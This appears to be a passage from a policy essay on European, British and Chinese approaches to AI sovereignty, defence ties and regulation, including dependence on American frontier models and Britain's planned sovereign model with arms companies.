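European governments have grown more interested in AI for defence since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mistral formed a partnership with the German defence company Helsing in February 2025. After a fund set up by Daniel Ek, Spotify's founder, led a €600 million investment in Helsing that June, several bands removed their music from Spotify in protest. Helsing kept the money, and there is little sign that the protest affected its business. Leung expected the public to oppose companies that sell to the military, but in this case the opposition fell on Spotify because Helsing had no consumers to lose.

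Europe's more serious problem is that most of the best models belong to American companies. A European government can fine these companies or keep them out of its market, but it can't direct them or stop the US government from cutting off supply, as the June 2026 order showed. European leaders met Dario Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order.

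The order gave supporters of home-grown AI a strong argument, though they already had plans. RUSI describes a European Technological Sovereignty Package that includes an open-source strategy and a proposed law to build up cloud and AI infrastructure. The Commission had been working on that law since 2025, before the loss of access. RUSI doubts that these efforts will bring genuine independence. A European model would still run mostly on American-designed chips, and its developer would have far less money than Anthropic or OpenAI. Open-weight models are a cheaper way to reduce the risk, but many of the best are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, on which Singapore has built its national programme.

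Britain's plan ties AI more openly to defence. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June that they would help design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Thales UK belongs to a French group, which complicates the word "sovereign". The companies know what armed forces need, but none of them has built a frontier model. The plan will probably produce something useful for secure government work well before it produces a competitor to Claude. If it succeeds, the arms industry would be making a general-purpose model instead of adapting someone else's, as it does in America.

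The British government said in 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models, but the country still has no such law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill.

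That order makes sense because a British law would have limited effect on models built in California or Hangzhou. It also lets the government put off a dispute with companies whose investment it wants. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill, which Parliament could pass without waiting for China or the United States.

### Which premises travel

| | Limits on transfers | Limits on conduct | Defence ties |
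|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips and some rented computing | State laws, mostly voluntary federal measures | Large contracts, punishment of Anthropic |
| China | Existing controls and a wider draft, pressure on staff not to travel | Strict national rules, especially on content | Many private suppliers, no visible refusals |
| European Union | Few on AI itself | Broad law, partly delayed | Left mostly to member states |
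| Britain | Few on AI itself | Mostly voluntary testing | Model planned with arms companies |

The premise about rivalry holds in China, but in Europe the effect of rivalry depends on whether a state has something its rivals lack. Where it does, rivalry leads it to restrict exports. Europe's main example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has limited sales of these machines to China. Where a state is behind, as most of Europe is on frontier models, rivalry leads it to subsidise its companies and relax the rules on them.

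Leung assumes that the state depends on companies within its own borders. European governments' important suppliers are foreign, so if these governments made threats like the ones Hegseth made against Anthropic, the threats would mostly be empty. They can regulate what these companies sell in Europe, but to be sure of having a frontier model in a crisis, they would have to build one or persuade another government to keep supplying it.

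In China, the state's aims also include keeping the Communist Party in power, which explains the content rules and the treatment of Ant better than growth, military strength or safety does. Other governments may have a weaker form of this motive, since the American government punished Anthropic partly for criticising it.

The account of public concern needs the most revision outside the United States. Public concern can influence a government that doesn't face elections, because officials fear unrest and because journalists and academics take part in writing rules. But the level of concern doesn't reliably predict how much a government regulates. Americans worry about AI more than Chinese people do and are at least as likely as Europeans to want it managed carefully, yet the United States has the weakest national rules of the three.
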